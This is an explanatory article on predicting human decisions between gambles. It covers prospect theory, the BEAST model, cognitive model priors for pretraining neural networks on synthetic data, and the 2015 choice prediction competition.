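# Predicting human decisions with cognitive model priors

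## Predicting choices and inferring preferences: the basic ideas

A cognitive model prior is a starting point for a machine-learning model, taken from a psychological theory of choice. The model learns to reproduce the theory's predictions before it learns from records of people's choices, so it can work with fewer records. Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019) proposed the method under that name in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*. A model of human choice can also be used to infer what people wanted from what they did.

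Most of the ideas behind predicting choices and inferring preferences come up in a simple choice between a sure $0 and a 50/50 chance of winning or losing $100. Most people take the sure $0. *From Anomalies to Forecasts*, by Erev, Ert and colleagues, cites an experiment with stakes of 100 in which only 22 percent of participants took the risk.

### What a gamble is worth

A gamble is an option whose possible payoffs each have a probability, which the person choosing may or may not know. Its expected value is the sum of its payoffs x, each multiplied by its probability p. For the gamble above, this is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, the same as for the sure option. People who cared only about expected value would have no reason to prefer either one.

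Expected utility theory replaces each amount x with u(x), a number for how much that amount matters to the person, and predicts that people pick the option with the largest sum of p·u(x). If u flattens out as people get richer, losing $100 hurts more than gaining $100 helps, so the person should refuse the gamble. But the flattening has very little effect at this scale. For someone with $10,000 whose utility is the logarithm of wealth, a common textbook assumption, the gamble is as bad as losing 50 cents, which hardly explains why nearly four in five people turn it down. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, call the observed asymmetry between gains and losses "far too extreme" for such explanations.

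Another finding conflicts with expected utility whatever the shape of u. In a 1979 experiment by Kahneman and Tversky, which Erev and colleagues also list, only 20 percent of people preferred an 80 percent chance of 4,000 to a sure 3,000. When the experimenters divided both probabilities by four, 65 percent preferred a 20 percent chance of 4,000 to a 25 percent chance of 3,000. Scaling both probabilities by the same factor cannot change which option has the higher expected utility, so no utility function can produce this switch.

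Kahneman and Tversky's answer was prospect theory. It keeps the form of the sum and changes both of its parts:

V = sum of π(p)·v(x)

Here v(x) is the subjective value of a gain or loss, which people judge relative to a reference point such as their present position. v(x) rises more and more slowly as gains grow, and it is steeper for losses than for gains. The weighting function π(p) overweights small probabilities and underweights moderate and high ones.

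In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman put numbers on these curves. They had 25 graduate students choose repeatedly between gambles and sure amounts over three one-hour sessions, and fitted the following formulas to each student:

v(x) = x^α for gains, and −λ·(−x)^α for losses

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

The median α was 0.88. The median λ, which measures loss aversion, was 2.25. The weighting function w plays the part of π, and its γ had a median of 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. (The 1992 version of the theory applies the weights to cumulative probabilities, but for a gamble with one gain and one loss the sum looks the same as before.)

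With these medians, the $100 gain has a value of 57.5 and the $100 loss a value of −129.5. The even chance of the gain has a weight of 0.421, and the even chance of the loss has a weight of 0.454. The gamble is therefore worth 0.421 × 57.5 − 0.454 × 129.5, or about −35, against 0 for the sure option, so the theory predicts a refusal. Nearly all of the negative value comes from loss aversion, since the gamble would be worth about −2 with λ set to 1.

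The formula is not exact even for the people whose choices were used to fit it. Tversky and Kahneman also asked them how large the gain would have to be to make a 50-50 bet acceptable if the possible loss was $100. The median answer was $202, but the formula predicts about $274 with the median parameters. The median of each parameter was taken separately, so the medians together need not describe any actual person.

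Parameter estimates also vary from one study to the next. Brown, Imai and colleagues collected 607 estimates of loss aversion and found a mean of 1.955, which would move the gamble's value from −35 to about −27 if everything else stayed the same. In *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025) collected 812 estimates of the other parameters from 166 papers. Their average curvature for gains corresponds to an exponent of about 0.67, well below 0.88. The general shape of the curves held up, but the estimates varied widely. The best single predictor of them was the method used to elicit the choices, which should make no difference according to the theory. Study characteristics together explained about half of the variation in curvature but only about a fifth of the variation in the weighting parameters. If someone applies prospect theory's published parameters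 to a new setting, the predictions are more likely to be right about the direction of an effect than about its size.

Prospect theory is one of many cognitive models, which are theories of behaviour written as formulas or programs. Some later models, such as BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools), drop the weighting function.

### From values to choice rates

A value of −35 against 0 implies that everyone refuses, yet 22 percent accepted. People differ, and the same person can answer the same question differently at different times. When Tversky and Kahneman's students valued six of the gambles again in a later session, their answers in the two sessions had an average correlation of only 0.55. Because of this variation, Bourgin and colleagues, like most researchers in this area, predict a choice rate, meaning the share of choices that go to each option.

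The usual way to turn values into choice rates is the softmax rule. For options A and B,

P(A) = exp(β·V_A) / (exp(β·V_A) + exp(β·V_B))

The better option gets the larger share of choices, and that share grows with the gap in value. In *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, Wilson and Collins (2019) describe the inverse temperature, β, as controlling how random choices are. At β = 0 people choose at random, and in the limit of infinite β they always choose the option with the higher value.

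Setting β to 0.037 makes the predicted choice rate for the opening gamble match the observed 22 percent. Erev and colleagues list choice rates for the same gamble at three smaller stakes, and the same β gives predictions for those too.

| Amount won or lost | Value under prospect theory | Predicted choice rate | Observed choice rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −34.6 | 22% (fitted) | 22% |
| 50 | −18.8 | 33% | 34% |
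| 10 | −4.6 | 46% | 48% |
| 1 | −0.6 | 49% | 49% |

Without the softmax rule, prospect theory implies refusal in every row, because the value is always negative. Erev and colleagues list the disappearance of loss aversion at low stakes among the findings that the theory cannot capture. With the rule, the predicted choice rate approaches 50 percent as the values get closer to zero. Alternatively, people may stop minding losses when the losses are small. These four figures cannot separate the two explanations, and they come from two experiments, one with single choices and the other with five consecutive choices.

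### Scoring a model

The most common score for predicted choice rates is the mean squared error (MSE), which is the squared difference between the predicted and observed rates, averaged over the problems. Over the last three rows of the table, the MSE is about 0.0002. Every gamble in the table has an expected value of zero, so a model based on expected value predicts 50 percent in every row, and its MSE is about 0.009.

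When the data are individual choices, researchers often use the negative log-likelihood. This is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the option the person picked, summed or averaged over all choices. Lower is better here as well, and the measure penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If 22 of 100 people take a gamble, a model that predicted 22 percent scores 0.53 per choice and one that predicted 50 percent scores 0.69. A model that predicted 3 percent scores 0.80, which is worse than the 50 percent prediction, even though it correctly predicted that most people would decline the gamble.

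Both scores exclude the first row of the table because that row was used to set β. A model should be tested on data that wasn't used to fit it, called held-out data or a test set. Wilson and Collins give an extreme example of what can go wrong otherwise, in which a model has one parameter for every choice in the data and each parameter is just what the person chose. The model fits those choices perfectly but can't predict new ones, a failure called overfitting.

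How much a held-out test shows depends on what the researchers held out. In *Machine Learning for Modeling Human Decisions*, Reichman, Peterson and Griffiths describe the usual case, in which a model learns from one set of choice problems and then predicts the same population's choices on problems it has not seen. Success on this test is good evidence that the model will predict that population's choices on similar problems, but weaker evidence that it will predict the choices of other people, or of the same people in a different setting. Accuracy in those last two cases is called transfer.

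### Why small data sets favour theory

On small data sets, a flexible learner such as a neural network often does not beat a formula with five or six parameters, even though it can represent almost any relation between a gamble and its choice rate, including the true one. The reason is the bias-variance trade-off.

The expected squared error of a model on new data has three sources. Bias is error from wrong assumptions, which remains however much data the model gets. Variance is error that arises because the model's predictions depend on the particular sample it was fitted to. The rest is noise in the data, which no model can remove. Strong assumptions raise bias and lower variance, and flexibility does the reverse. *Deep learning for small and big data in psychiatry* illustrates extreme variance with a line fitted to a single data point. Infinitely many lines pass exactly through the point,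 and at most one of them is the true relation.

Choice data are noisy enough for this to matter. If 100 people each make one choice and the true choice rate is 22 percent, the observed rate will typically be off by about 4 percentage points, or about 8 with only 25 people. For gambles like those in the last three rows of the table, even a perfect model would have an MSE of about 0.002 with 100 people per problem. The prospect theory predictions had a smaller error than that, so unless the samples were much larger, some of the agreement is luck.

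A flexible learner with only a few hundred such figures cannot distinguish real bumps from spurious ones, so it will fit many spurious ones. Prospect theory cannot fit most of these because its curves cannot take those shapes. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, apply this reasoning to a data set of 90 pairs of gambles, with 11 numbers describing each pair. They argue that with so few examples for so many features, carefully chosen assumptions matter more than flexibility, but that flexibility should matter more as data accumulate. Bourgin and colleagues note that psychologists have typically developed their theories on data sets of hundreds of points or fewer.

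Statisticians call the assumptions a learner brings to the data its inductive bias. In Bayesian statistics, these assumptions take the form of a prior, a set of beliefs about the answer before the data arrive. *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* connects inductive bias and priors for psychological models. A cognitive model prior is an attempt to use theory to guide the learner where data are scarce, and to use data to correct the theory where they are plentiful.

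### Forwards to actions, backwards to wants

So far, we have used models to predict what people will choose from what they value. Ho and Griffiths call a model used this way a forward model. They want it to be accurate in a given setting and to generalize to any setting where an engineer might need a prediction, but they observe that improving one has tended to worsen the other. Expected utility theory generalizes easily, because known utilities are enough to predict choices in any new situation, but its predictions are often wrong. The long list of biases that psychologists have documented is more accurate in the situations where they found each bias, but it gives little help in guessing which bias will dominate in a new one.

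An inverse model infers beliefs, goals and desires from actions. A machine meant to help someone needs such a model because people want different things and nobody can list all those wants in advance.

Most work on inverse models concerns sequences of actions, which researchers describe as a Markov decision process. Such a process consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and a reward function, which assigns a number to how much the person values each state or outcome. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Planning means looking for a good policy given a reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) works in the other direction, inferring the reward function from observed behaviour.

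To do that, IRL needs a human model, which is an assumption about how preferences lead to actions. A common choice is Boltzmann rationality, also called noisy rationality, which assumes that people take better actions with exponentially higher probability. This is the softmax rule again, but with a gamble's value replaced by the total future reward a person can expect after an action. The assumption is convenient, but it is unreliable when people make systematic mistakes.

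Ho and Griffiths describe an experiment in which people cross a grid of coloured tiles to a goal worth 10 points, and some tiles cost 2 points. Suppose an observer of a similar game does not know whether orange tiles are harmless or cost 2 points, and thinks both are equally likely. The direct route crosses one orange tile. A detour avoids it, but the extra steps cost the walker 1 point of effort. The direct route is therefore better by 1 point if orange is harmless, and the detour is better by 1 point if orange is costly. With β = 1, a Boltzmann-rational walker takes the detour 27 percent of the time if orange is harmless and 73 percent of the time if it is costly. After seeing one detour, the observer should put the probability that orange is costly at 73 percent. A second detour raises it to 88 percent.

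The inference depends on an accurate human model. If the walker took the detour out of habit, the observer becomes more confident about orange tiles without having learned anything about them. A mismatch between the assumed human model and how people really decide is called misspecification.

A misspecified model can distort the preferences inferred from how people value gambles. Tversky and Kahneman's students gave a 1 percent chance of $200 a median value of $10. An observer who assumes that people take probabilities at face value must conclude that $200 is worth 100 times as much to them as $10, which implies a strong appetite for large prizes. The students gave an even chance of $200 a median value of $76, so the same observer must conclude that $76 is worth half as much to them as $200, which implies that extra money matters less as the amount grows. Under the 1992 weighting function,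 1 percent counts as about 5.5 percent and 50 percent as about 42 percent. With these weights, a single, gently curved value function comes close to fitting both answers.

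## How a cognitive model becomes a prior for a neural network

The cognitive model that Bourgin and colleagues turned into a prior, BEAST, assumes that people respond to an option's expected value and also imagine a few of its possible outcomes, often in a biased way. It has no weighting function and no curve for the value of money. Erev and colleagues designed it this way after finding it difficult to fit one pair of such curves to 14 known patterns of choice, including loss aversion and the changes that come with experience.

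### What BEAST computes

One problem in their experiments offers 16 for sure (option A) or a gamble (option B). The gamble pays only 1 in 60 percent of cases, 44 or 48 in 10 percent each, and 50 in the remaining 20 percent. BEAST predicts the choice rate by simulating individual decision makers, called agents. An agent chooses A when

(EV_A − EV_B) + (S_A − S_B) + e > 0

Here EV is an option's expected value, S is the average of the outcomes the agent imagines for it, and e is random noise. The expected value of B is 19.8, so the first bracket is −3.8, which favours B.

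Each agent imagines one outcome for each of the two options, and does this one to three times. Each time, the agent uses one of four "sampling tools", which give different results in this problem.

| Sampling tool | How the agent imagines outcomes | Result in this problem |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | Draws from the stated probabilities | A is better 60% of the time |
| Equal weighting | Treats all of an option's outcomes as equally likely | B averages 35.75 and is better 75% of the time |
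| Pessimism | Assumes the worst outcome of each option | 16 against 1, so A is better |
| Sign | Draws from the stated probabilities, but registers only gain or loss | Both options always give a gain, so they tie |

With the unbiased tool, the agent draws a random number between 0 and 1 and takes the outcome at that percentile of each option. Using the same number for both options matters when both are risky. In a choice between a 25 percent chance of 3 and a 20 percent chance of 4, a draw of 0.77 gives 3 from the first option and nothing from the second, while a draw of 0.87 gives 3 from the first and 4 from the second.

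With the pessimism tool, an agent compares the worst outcomes only if the problem contains a possible gain and the smaller of the two worst outcomes is small enough relative to the larger. Here the ratio is 1 to 16, which is low enough for nearly nine in ten agents, and the rest use equal weighting instead. With the sign tool, the agent replaces every gain with the difference between the best and worst payoffs in the problem, here 49, and every loss with the negative of that number.

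With Erev and colleagues' parameter values, agents use one of the three biased tools about half the time before they see any results. After one trial with feedback, that share falls to about 36 percent, and the unbiased tool starts using remembered outcomes instead of the stated probabilities. This part of the model reflects the finding that people who see the results of their choices move towards the option that pays more on most trials.

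The noise comes from a normal distribution. Its standard deviation varies between agents and averages 3.5 units of payoff. The noise is zero when one option dominates the other, meaning it offers at least as good a chance of reaching any given payoff.

Suppose an agent imagines three outcomes of B: 1 with the unbiased tool, 48 with equal weighting and 1 with pessimism. They average 16.67, so the second bracket is −0.67 and the total before noise is −4.47. With a noise standard deviation of 3.5, the agent still chooses A about 10 percent of the time. An agent who imagines only one outcome, using pessimism, has a total of −3.8 + 15 = 11.2 before noise and almost always chooses A.

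BEAST's prediction is the average over thousands of such agents, whose noise, biases and number of imagined outcomes vary at random. On this problem, the agents choose B about 60 percent of the time before feedback. Those who imagine one outcome choose B 49 percent of the time, and those who imagine three choose it 70 percent. The 125 people in the experiment chose B 50.4 percent of the time, so the squared error is about 0.010, a little worse than BEAST's average of 0.0073 on the 90 problems that Erev and colleagues used to set its parameters.

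The same assumptions cover the choice between a sure $0 and an even chance of winning or losing $100. The expected values are equal, and three of the four tools are equally likely to favor either option. Only the pessimism tool consistently favors the sure $0, because it compares the worst outcomes, 0 and −100. With stakes of $1, it compares 0 with −1, and that difference is small relative to the noise. BEAST can therefore produce loss aversion at high stakes and indifference at low ones without a loss-aversion parameter.

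Erev and colleagues admit that BEAST is inelegant and may overfit, since they added some of its assumptions after seeing the results. It also underestimates how often people repeat their last choice. Participants did so on 83 to 87 percent of trials, while simulated agents did so on fewer than 65 percent. This failure does not affect the average choice rates, but a network trained on BEAST receives only those averages, so it cannot learn from them how people differ from one another.

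### From theory to synthetic data

BEAST has no formula for a choice rate, so a computer has to run the simulation to get one. According to *The Importance of Non-analytic Models in Decision Making Research*, this is why a recent large comparison of decision models left BEAST out. It also makes BEAST awkward to combine with neural networks, which learn by following the slope of an error function. Bourgin and colleagues avoided the difficulty by using the theory as a source of data. A cognitive model takes a problem x and returns a prediction f(x), so researchers can generate as many pairs of x and f(x) as they like, including for problems that no one has ever been asked. Their recipe has three steps:

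1. Generate a large number of choice problems and record the cognitive model's prediction for each.
2. Train a neural network to reproduce those predictions.
3. Fine-tune the network on a small set of human choices.

Bourgin and colleagues built two synthetic data sets, one for each of two Choice Prediction Competitions, contests held in 2015 and 2018 in which research teams forecast choice rates for unseen problems. For the first, synth15, they sampled about 100,000 problems and labelled them with the original BEAST. For the second, synth18, they labelled about 85,000 problems with a revised BEAST. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes the revision, which changed which choices agents find obvious, added noise to complicated problems and made agents learn faster from feedback when probabilities are hidden.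 Bourgin and colleagues removed duplicates and every problem that already appeared in the competitions.

The human training data were far smaller than the synthetic data. The 2015 competition supplied 90 training problems with five blocks of trials each, or 450 choice rates, so there were more than a thousand synthetic problems for every human one. The 2018 competition supplied 210 training problems and 1,050 choice rates.

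A cognitive model prior can cover a narrower range of problems than the cognitive model it came from, because the way the problems are generated limits what the network can learn from the theory. The algorithm Plonsky and colleagues give for the 2018 problems targets an expected value between −10 and 30 for option A, and typically puts option B's within about five units of that. It discards any problem with a payoff below −50 or above 256, and hides the probabilities of option B in about a fifth of problems. BEAST can produce a prediction for a gamble over 10,000, but a network trained on these problems has no training examples with payoffs that large, so its prediction would depend on how it extrapolates.

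The network is small, with three hidden layers of 200, 275 and 100 units. It takes in 12 numbers that describe the two gambles and the block of trials, and it outputs a choice rate between 0 and 1. Bourgin and colleagues chose this design after trying about 20,000 configurations. They also kept the network sparse by removing weak connections and adding random new ones after each pass through the data. The sparse version had fewer than 10,000 parameters, compared with about 100,000 for the best fully connected one. They found that sparsity reduced overfitting, but they do not consider it essential to the method.

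For the third step, the researchers used a learning rate of 0.000001, a thousandth of the 0.001 in their general training set-up. The learning rate scales each adjustment to the network's weights. Larger adjustments risk catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned from one data set as it trains on another. A network that lost what it learned from BEAST would have only 450 noisy choice rates to learn from.

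Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, reused synth15 to pretrain networks. Networks trained only on the 2015 competition data overfitted so badly that the researchers did not report the results. A more flexible network overfitted the 2015 data even after pretraining on synth15, so how much protection a prior gives depends on how easily the network can move away from it.

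### Why the starting weights count as a prior

A network that has learned BEAST well starts out predicting about 60 percent for option B in the problem above. Fine-tuning then trains it on the human figure of 50.4 percent, and each step adjusts the weights slightly to lower the prediction. Predictions for similar gambles should fall too, while those for very different gambles should hardly change. Where there are no human data, the network should still predict roughly what BEAST would.

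A Bayesian prior is normally an explicit probability distribution. Bourgin and colleagues never write one down, and describe theirs as implicit: fine-tuning keeps the network close to its pretrained weights instead of close to arbitrary ones. The explicit version would be a penalty on distance from those weights. If w stands for the weights and w₀ for their values after pretraining, the network would minimize

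(error on human data) + λ·‖w − w₀‖²

With a suitable measure of error, this finds the most probable weights under a prior in which each weight is normally distributed around its pretrained value. A larger λ means a more confident prior.

Limiting training to a small number of small steps has a similar effect. For example, suppose the error on the human data is a quadratic function of a single weight, with curvature s. A higher s means the data constrain the weight more tightly. With the penalty scaled to match, the weight moves a fraction s/(s + λ) of the way from its starting value to the value that best fits the data. After t steps of gradient descent at a small learning rate η, it has moved a fraction 1 − (1 − ηs)^t of the way. Set λ = 1 and ηt = 1. If s is 9, the weight moves 90 percent of the way with the penalty and more than 99 percent with gradient descent. If s is 0.1, it moves only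 9 or 10 percent with either. With both methods, weights that the human data barely constrain stay near the values learned from BEAST.

For a real network the resemblance is looser, because its error surface is not a simple bowl and the optimizer that Bourgin and colleagues used rescales the step for each weight. The penalty also pulls towards BEAST throughout training, whereas the influence of the starting weights tends to wear off. Researchers who rely on starting weights can control the strength of the prior only indirectly, through the learning rate and the stopping point.

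Another drawback applies to both. Distance between weights is a poor guide to distance between predictions, since a small change in one weight may alter many predictions and a large change in another may alter none. An auxiliary loss works on the predictions directly. The network continues to train on synthetic problems during fine-tuning, and minimizes

(error on human data) + μ·(error on BEAST's predictions)

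This should protect what the network has learned about problems that people have not answered, but it also permanently biases the network towards BEAST's mistakes. If the human answer to the problem above and BEAST's answer to a near-identical one carried equal weight, the network would predict about 55 percent for B, although the best evidence supports 50. Bourgin and colleagues suggest that the penalty and the auxiliary loss might each improve generalization, but report no results for either.

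Erev and colleagues set BEAST's parameters using the same 90 problems on which the 2015 network was later fine-tuned, so those problems influence both the prior and the fine-tuning. A test on separate problems is still valid, but the overlap may make BEAST appear to need less correction than it does.

### Other ways to build theory into a learner

Researchers can also give the theory to the learner as extra inputs, or features. Plonsky and colleagues did this with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts problems by a series of yes-or-no tests. Their forest had 31 features: 14 that describe the problem, 16 that describe things people might respond to, and BEAST's prediction. Twelve of the 16 come from the mechanisms in BEAST. One of these is the probability that A pays more minus the probability that B does, which is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 in the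 problem above. Accuracy fell when they removed either the behavioural features or BEAST's prediction.

Using features makes the result easier to explain. The winning entry in 2018 used the same kinds of input with a different tree-based algorithm, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.963 with BEAST's, so BEAST's mechanisms account for most of what it predicts. But an expert has to break the theory into parts, and Bourgin and colleagues point out that there may be more than one way to do so. The method also requires running BEAST on every new problem, whereas a fine-tuned network needs only the description of the gambles. A later version of *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* reports that a model of this type, BEAST-GB, outperforms deep learning even on large data sets.

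A stricter approach is to build the theory's formula into the network. Ho and Griffiths describe networks that compute choice rates from the sum of π(p)·u(x), as prospect theory does, but learn the curves π and u from people's choices. Reichman and colleagues note that such a network can match an unconstrained one with less data if the theory's assumptions are right. If they are wrong, the network has a bias that more data cannot remove. BEAST does not fit this formula, because the formula gives B the same value whatever A offers, while a BEAST agent's treatment of B depends partly on how B's worst outcome compares with A's.

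Peterson and colleagues loosened the constraint in 2021 with a model called a mixture of theories, which Reichman and colleagues summarize as

V(A) = Σᵢ [Σⱼ ωⱼ·uⱼ(xᵢ)]·[Σₖ ωₖ·πₖ(pᵢ)]

The model contains several value curves and several weighting curves. A neural network takes the whole problem as input and sets the weights ω, which determine how much each curve counts, so loss aversion can be strong in one problem and weak in another. The curves remain easy to interpret, but the network that weights them is harder to interpret. Pretraining gives up the interpretable curves from the start but does not permanently limit what the network can learn.

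A network can also be pretrained on data that doesn't come from a cognitive model. In *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) trained a small language model (a network that predicts the next symbol in a sequence) on a million equations of the kind used to calculate expected values, such as 0.5 × 100 = 50. The equations contained no human choices or psychological theory. The researchers then froze the network, extracted its internal representations of each option's expected value and of the difference between the two, and fitted a logistic regression to predict human choice rates from those representations.

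On more than 13,000 risky-choice problems, the regression explained 70.8 percent of the variance in choices, compared with 51.5 percent for prospect theory and 31.6 percent for the difference in expected value. When the regression used an untrained network of the same design, it explained 21.0 percent. These numbers measure fit more than forecasting, because Zhu and colleagues fitted the regression to the same human choices it was explaining. They reported a cross-validated check in an appendix.

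Their explanation is that biases can arise from practice with everyday numbers, where small amounts are common and probabilities cluster near 0 and 1. The evidence for that part is weaker, because a network trained on evenly spread numbers did almost as well, at 69.3 percent, and was slightly ahead on one of the two data sets about choices between earlier and later payments. Corrupting the answers in the everyday equations lowered the figure further, to 61.4 percent. Learning to calculate seems to have mattered more than learning which numbers are common.

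Zhu and colleagues also found curves like those of prospect theory inside the network trained on everyday numbers. The probability curve had a γ of 0.58, close to the 0.61 that Tversky and Kahneman estimated for gains. The value curve matched less well, with an exponent of 0.42 for gains against their 0.88, and a loss-aversion parameter of 1.4 against their 2.25. Networks trained on evenly spread numbers had less human-like curves yet predicted nearly as well, so the curves probably explain little of the success.

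A practical disadvantage of arithmetic pretraining is that the network cannot predict choices until a regression is fitted to human data, whereas a network trained on BEAST can predict choice rates before it is trained on any human answers. But the arithmetic network also works for choices between earlier and later payments, which BEAST does not cover.

### How good the theory has to be

Bourgin and colleagues asked how complex a theory must be to make a useful prior, and whether expected utility or prospect theory would be enough, but they did not answer these questions. BEAST took years of research on choice to develop, and most kinds of human decision have no equivalent. If a rough theory works nearly as well, researchers could use the method in many more areas.

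Plonsky and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They gave a random forest the predictions of one theory at a time and tested it on 48 new problems with stated probabilities and no feedback. The theories included BEAST, prospect theory, decision by sampling and the priority heuristic. According to decision by sampling, people tally simple comparisons with the other option and with remembered amounts. According to the priority heuristic, people compare the worst payoffs, then their probabilities, then the best payoffs, and stop at the first clear difference.

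| Theory | MSE of the theory alone | MSE of a forest given its predictions |
|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 0.0100 | 0.0092 |
| Prospect theory with softmax | 0.0198 | 0.0190 |
| Prospect theory without softmax | 0.1406 | 0.0232 |
| Decision by sampling | 0.0434 | 0.0311 |
| Priority heuristic | 0.2378 | 0.0375 |

The forest improved on every theory, but its error was lowest with BEAST and twice as large with the next best theory, prospect theory with softmax. The comparison is not perfectly even, because BEAST's parameters came from a larger set of problems, including ones with feedback and hidden probabilities. It also doesn't include a forest without a theory, so we can use it to rank the theories but not to tell how much each one adds.

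A weak theory may do more harm as a prior than as a feature, because a prior's predictions need to be roughly right. Prospect theory without softmax predicts that everyone makes the same choice. That is badly wrong as a choice rate, but it is still useful for sorting problems, and a random forest can learn to translate it. Plonsky and colleagues note that a forest would do just as well if BEAST's predictions were reversed, so that 60 percent became 40. A network pretrained on the reversed predictions would have to unlearn them in very small steps from a few hundred human choice rates.

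Zhu and colleagues' arithmetic study suggests that practice in calculating expected values may be enough to give a network useful representations of gambles. If so, some of the benefit of pretraining on BEAST may have little to do with its psychology. The network may simply be learning how amounts and probabilities combine, which it could also learn from expected utility theory. The direct test would be to pretrain identical networks on the predictions of expected value, prospect theory and BEAST, then fine-tune each on the same human choices. Bourgin and colleagues did not run this test. Plonsky and colleagues' comparison cannot replace it because they used the theories as features, and Zhu and colleagues' study cannot because they kept their network frozen.

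*Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) extends the method to lotteries described in words. Its language models train first on 20,000 numerical problems labelled by BEAST and then on human choices between the described lotteries. Bourgin and colleagues had proposed extending the method to choices among more than two gambles by adding a new input layer to the pretrained network, training that layer alone, and then fine-tuning the whole network. This would work only if the network had learned something general about what gambles are worth to people, and not just how to compare two of them.

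## Prediction competitions

In January 2015, Erev and colleagues posted BEAST online, along with people's choices in 90 problems, and challenged other researchers to build a better model. Entries had to predict choices in 60 further problems. Entrants could not look up the answers, because the organisers ran the experiment on those 60 problems only in April and published the results after the deadline in May.

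### Why forecast instead of fit

An ordinary held-out test shows when a model's parameters fit its training data too closely. It is less good at showing when a researcher who has seen all the data has tried many models and kept the one that happens to do well on the held-out part. Erev and colleagues had reason to worry about this because they wanted one model to explain 14 known anomalies. Psychologists had proposed several kinds of mental process to explain them, so some combination was bound to fit. Nobody can select a model this way using results that do not exist yet, so testing on a future experiment also constrained the organisers, who had added some of BEAST's assumptions after seeing the first results.

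BEAST's MSE was 0.0073 on the 90 problems used to fit its parameters and 0.0098 on the 60 new ones. The winning entry's MSE rose from 0.0059 to 0.0089. Both errors may have risen partly because the new problems were harder, but the winner's lead over BEAST also shrank, from 0.0014 to 0.0009.

However, the competition required little transfer. Entrants knew that the new problems would come from the same range as the old ones and that the participants would again be students at the same two Israeli universities.

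### The problems

Each problem in the 2015 competition (CPC15) is a choice between option A, which has at most two outcomes, and option B, which has up to ten. Eleven numbers describe the problem. Most set the payoffs and probabilities, and the rest determine whether the options' payoffs are correlated, whether B's probabilities are hidden, and whether people see the results of their choices.

The organisers picked 30 of the training problems by hand to reproduce the 14 anomalies, only four of which prospect theory was originally built to explain. A computer drew the other 60 training problems and all the test problems at random. Choice rates differed in the expected direction for all 14 anomalies, but most of the effects were weaker than in the original studies. For example, 42 percent of participants preferred an 80 percent chance of 4 to a sure 3, and 61 percent preferred a 20 percent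 chance of 4 to a 25 percent chance of 3. The figures in Kahneman and Tversky's version were 20 and 65 percent. In a version of the Ellsberg paradox, only 37 percent chose a gamble with unknown odds over an even chance of the same prize. The splitting effect, in which dividing a good outcome into slightly worse ones makes an option more attractive, was barely visible. Replacing a 40 percent chance of 50 with chances of 44, 48 and 50 raised the choice rate from 49.9 to 50.4 percent.

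Every participant faced 30 problems and made 25 choices in each. In each problem, they saw no results for the first five choices, but after each later choice the screen showed what both options had paid. The organisers paid real money for one randomly selected choice. They had considered hypothetical payoffs, but in a pilot study more than 30 percent of participants preferred a hypothetical gamble with a 10 percent chance of losing 1,000 and a 90 percent chance of gaining 1 over getting nothing.

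Feedback changed behaviour, and sometimes reversed an anomaly. The share of people who preferred the 80 percent chance of 4 to the sure 3 rose from 42 percent to 65 percent by the last five trials. The share who chose a 5 percent chance of 20 over a sure 1 fell from 39 to 29 percent, as if the rare prize had come to matter less. Feedback generally moved people towards the option with the higher expected value when that option also paid more on most trials. The correlation between this shift and how often the option paid more was 0.65 in the randomly drawn training problems and 0.71 in the test experiment.

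For each problem, a model had to predict five choice rates, one per block of five trials. It therefore had to forecast how people would learn, and it was given none of their earlier choices.

### CPC15

Twenty-five teams submitted models. Fourteen of the models were variants of BEAST, three built on prospect theory, seven relied mainly on machine learning or similar statistics, and one adapted a theory of learning from remembered cases. BEAST variants took the top 12 places, and seven of them beat the original. The winners, Doron Cohen and Oded Cohen, added to BEAST a tendency to avoid options with many outcomes or hidden probabilities when the payoffs are far apart, and to favour them when the payoffs are close together. One test problem offered a choice between a sure payoff of 3 and a payoff between 2 and 6 with hidden probabilities. Before feedback, 73 percent of people chose the uncertain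 option. This was one of the four problems that BEAST predicted least accurately.

Erev, Tarabeih and Barkan (2026), in *On the Cost of Conforming to Reviewers’ Expectations*, argue that the result is evidence against prospect theory's working assumptions, in particular the assumption that people believe the probabilities they are told. They think peer review rewards researchers for sharing their reviewers' assumptions, and that competitions weaken this pressure because accuracy alone decides the ranking. They propose that journals accept some papers on condition that someone organises a competition. They acknowledge that citations of prospect theory have kept growing, and that its defenders can say it was meant more for understanding than for forecasting.

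But a competition can push entrants toward similar models. Entrants started with a working copy of BEAST and its score, so adjusting it was the obvious way to place well. The 14 variants are therefore not 14 independent findings in its favour. The three entries based on prospect theory are a small sample of how it might perform. The rules also favoured theory-based models, since each entry had to reproduce all 14 anomalies and include a short verbal description. Four models failed to reproduce them all, although the organisers found that these would have ranked low anyway.

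After the results were public, Plonsky, Erev and colleagues (2017) gave machine learning a fairer test in *Psychological Forest*, training standard algorithms on the 90 problems and scoring them on the 60. The table gives MSE × 100, so a score of 1.00 means a typical error of 10 percentage points. For neural networks and for nearest neighbours (which predicts from the most similar training problems), it shows the best of several versions.

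| Model | MSE × 100 on the CPC15 test problems |
|---|---|
| Predicting 50 percent every time | 7.62 |
| Neural network, raw description of the problem | 7.39 |
| Nearest neighbours, raw description | 7.15 |
| Random forest, raw description | 6.13 |
| Support vector machine, raw description | 5.52 |
| Random forest, raw description and four simple differences | 1.42 |
| BEAST | 0.99 |
| Competition winner | 0.88 |
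| Random forest, with 13 features from BEAST's mechanisms added | 0.87 |
| Random forest, with BEAST's own prediction added as well | 0.70 |

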